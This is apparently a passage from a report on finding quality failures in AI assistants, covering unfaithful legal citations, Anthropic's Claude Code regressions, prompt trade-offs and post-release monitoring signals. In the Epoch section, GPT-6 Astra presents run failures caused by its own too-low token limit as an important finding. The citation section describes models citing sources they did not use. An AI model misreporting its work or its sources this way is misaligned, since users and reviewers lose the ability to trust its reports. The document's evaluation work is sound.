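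Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that misgrounded answers may be worse than invented cases. A lawyer can easily expose an invented case because a search won't find it, but exposing a misgrounded answer means reading a real case and comparing it with the claim. Padding adds to this work because the lawyer has to check each extra claim. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

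The rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. It also notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, but one case doesn't show how often the current tools cite the wrong source.

### Does the source matter if the answer is right?

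An employee who opens clause 4.2 and finds "five days" has everything they need, whether or not the assistant read the clause. The clause states the rule either way, so Abbas and colleagues seem wrong to say that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. If a model produces a public fact from its training data and a document independently supports it, the reader arguably has slightly better evidence than if the model had just copied the document.

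An answer that a model takes from memory instead of the document can become wrong when the document changes. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about public regulations and takes 8% of its answers from memory. As long as the regulations stay the same, all 1,000 answers can be correct and have citations that support them. If an update then changes the answers to a quarter of the questions, and the assistant relies on memory as often for those questions as for the rest, about 20 answers will be wrong. An accuracy test before the update would not have revealed this problem.

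Value substitution simulates such an update. A change of two to five years is about as plausible as a real correction, and the two Qwen models tested that way kept the old value in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases. An answer that kept the old value would probably still cite the new text as its source, and readers would see the contradiction only if they opened that text.

Readers who have to verify an answer need a citation that supports it. A lawyer can't file a correct statement about the right to same-sex marriage with *Miranda* as its authority, and has to do the research again to find *Obergefell*. If the citation leads to the right case and the lawyer reads it, faithfulness (whether the model actually used that case to produce its answer) adds very little.

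Most readers don't open every source. They take a citation to mean that the answer came from the document, which is false when the citation is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be hard to interpret, so even a reader who opens the source may not be able to tell whether it supports the claim. Such a reader depends more on the model having used the document properly.

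Every answer is therefore worth checking for support, while faithfulness is better tested on the system as a whole. A developer of the leave assistant could make a test copy of the policy and change the values most likely to be updated, such as the limits and the deadline, one at a time. If the assistant keeps giving the old value, it will probably do the same when the real policy changes.

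## How are these failures found in products already in use?

Tests before release can't cover everything people do with a product. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse, and users noticed before the company's tests did. Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands, and each of these actions is a tool call. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to these changes:

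| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort (medium instead of high) | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A word limit on replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss in capability. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic added notices about the setting.

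The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context so that the model can refer to the reasons for earlier edits. It also uses a cache, a temporary store of text the model has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache is empty and the model has to process the conversation again. To reduce that work, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block.

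Suppose the model decides early in a session not to rename a function because a second program depends on it. Several messages later, the function is still in the context but the reason for leaving it alone has been deleted, so the model may rename it. Users said Claude Code was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

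Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. To reduce this verbosity, Anthropic added a word limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss in performance. After the release, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt to measure their effects. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and Anthropic withdrew it.

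Anthropic says the limit did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, but doesn't say which of its two parts mattered. The 25-word limit on text between tool calls seems the more likely cause, because it had no exception and an agent can use that text to note what it has found and plan the next step. That would fit the earlier experiments in which brevity did harm because the model left out its working.

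### Why users noticed first

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day, but many used versions for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and ordinary automated tests never leave a session idle that long. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

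The timing of the three faults made them hard to separate. Two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. The bug affected only users who left a session idle. Both lower effort and missing reasoning could make the model seem less intelligent, so two people with the same complaint could have different problems. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

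Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It will test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and measure the effect of each line by removing it. Changes that might make a model less capable will reach users gradually, after a longer trial period. It is also improving its automated code reviewer. When given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

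### Advice that helps one task and harms another

Experiments by Commey show why a change to a prompt needs testing on several kinds of task. Commey ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each:

- **Extraction:** return details from a text, such as an invoice, in JSON, a format that other programs can read, with nothing before or after it.
- **Documents:** answer a question from a supplied text, with a citation and the expected words.
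- **Instructions:** follow a rule about format, such as a number of bullet points, or refuse when appropriate.

There were five prompts. The basic one described the task. The others added a short reminder to follow instructions, general rules after the user's request, a full set of improved system instructions, or general advice worded to avoid conflict with the task. A case counted as a success only if the answer passed every check. These are the successes out of 30:

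| Task and model | Basic | Reminder | General rules | Full instructions | Compatible advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Documents, Llama | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Documents, Qwen | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The general rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 and cut its document score from 26 to 9. Its total over all three tasks fell only slightly, from 50 to 48 out of 90, so a developer who looked just at the total would have missed both effects. The total is even more misleading with the full instructions, which raised it to 65 but lowered the document score by ten.

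Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, but Llama's from 19 to 16 could easily be. Extraction improved in large part because the basic prompt had started from a low score, often producing JSON with explanations or formatting around it. The document test checked only for citation markers, expected words and the right response when the text had no answer, so a lower score doesn't prove that the answers became less true. Commey wrote all the prompts and tests, and ran each case once. The results show that such a trade-off can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does in larger models.

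Commey recommends a standing set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. A set of that size can catch a collapse like Qwen's, but probably not a loss like the one in Claude Code. If two prompts each pass a share $p$ of $n$ cases, chance alone can produce a difference of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a pass rate of 70%, this margin is 9 percentage points for 200 cases. It takes about 1,800 cases to bring it down to 3 points. (Running both prompts on the same cases and comparing them one by one can reduce the number.)

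### What each signal misses

After release, a developer can also learn from how people use the product. For the leave assistant, the common signals would probably respond like this:

| Signal | Padded answer | Missing deadline | Wrong clause cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating given at once | Could go up or down | No effect, because the answer looks complete | No effect unless the employee opens the clause |
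| Complaint | Rare | Comes in December, after the employee has lost the leave | Rare |
| Repeated question | Possible, if the employee overlooks the answer | Only if the employee suspects there is a deadline | Unlikely |
| Abandoned session | Unclear, since satisfied users leave too | Unclear | Unclear |
| Average answer length | Rises | Falls, which looks like an improvement | No effect |
| Expert review | Finds it | Finds it if the expert knows the policy | Finds it if the expert opens the clause |

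Only expert review can find all three faults, but it covers the fewest answers. The signals that cover every conversation are nearly useless for finding omissions, because users rarely notice what is missing.

#### Ratings and official evaluations

Ratings also depend on more than an answer's content. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of an assistant that answers from British government guidance. In a survey of people who used it in the government's app, 73% of the 45 respondents found it useful and 64% were satisfied, a difference of four people. In a separate study with 144 participants, satisfaction rose when answers arrived faster. A change that makes a model faster but less thorough could therefore improve its ratings, at least until users discover what is missing.

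The same evaluation reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest test. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and they counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. The Government Digital Service says that an "inaccurate" answer often covers only some parts of the question. Omissions therefore make up some of the remaining 10%, but a reader can't tell how much.

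The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer. During the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the team had the assistant ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. A score based only on the answers given would not have shown this problem.

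Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, which include completeness, separate from accuracy, but not length. Each new version has to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on another, a requirement that the general rules in Commey's test would have failed. After the assistant's limited release, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot, over more than 15,000 questions. Neither account gives a separate score for completeness or an average answer length.

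#### Complaints and logs

Complaints about Claude Code's quality led Anthropic to investigate, but complaints describe symptoms rather than causes and come mostly from people who are watching the model work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who points out that quality drops are obvious in conversation but can go unnoticed for several tasks in an automated pipeline.

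Logs can show changes in how an agent works. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. Such a shift is a useful warning because it can be detected without anyone rating the answers, but it can't establish the cause. The agent could have researched less because of lower effort or lost reasoning, or because users brought simpler tasks. InfoQ considers the symptoms she reported a close match for Anthropic's account, though that account doesn't confirm all of her findings.

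#### Expert review

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, and one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

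The reviewers found faults that a check of individual facts could miss. Fable 5.1 made a chart with too much information to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one from the same request. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The runs did fail, but someone had to understand the experiment to see that the low limit was the cause.

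*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model's work therefore still needs to be read, even if the model has a high benchmark score. However, the test is small and somewhat harder than the full range of work that models do at Epoch, since Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

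Reviewers can also sort failures by type, which gives more detail than a single score. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare agents' work on real freelance projects with that of paid professionals. In an early analysis of failed submissions, Scale AI found that 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with source files missing or videos cut short. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5, so the early breakdown may not describe current failures. A program could catch faults such as an empty folder, which would leave reviewers more time for those that need judgement.

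### Checks for the Claude Code faults

Four checks would probably have caught the faults in Claude Code sooner:

1. **For the lower effort, let users compare results.** Have a sample of users do the same kinds of task at both settings, without telling them which is which, and ask which result they would rather have, given the wait. Anthropic already knew that medium effort was slightly less capable, so another accuracy test would have added little.
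2. **For the lost reasoning, test a resumed session.** Start a task on the public version, simulate an idle hour, then send at least two messages and inspect what the program sends to the model. One message isn't enough, because the first deletion was intentional. In live use, a session that keeps missing the cache after its first resumed message would reveal the same bug.
3. **For the word limit, test the prompt with and without that line.** Use each model that will receive it, include long coding tasks, and report each kind of task separately. The set needs enough cases to detect the smallest loss that the developer would care about.
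4. **To separate the causes, run the same tasks on the public version every day.** Include some resumed sessions, and record the date of every change to the product. Large drops would show up at once. At a 70% pass rate, 450 tasks a day would take about four days to reveal a 3-point loss, which is as long as the word limit lasted.
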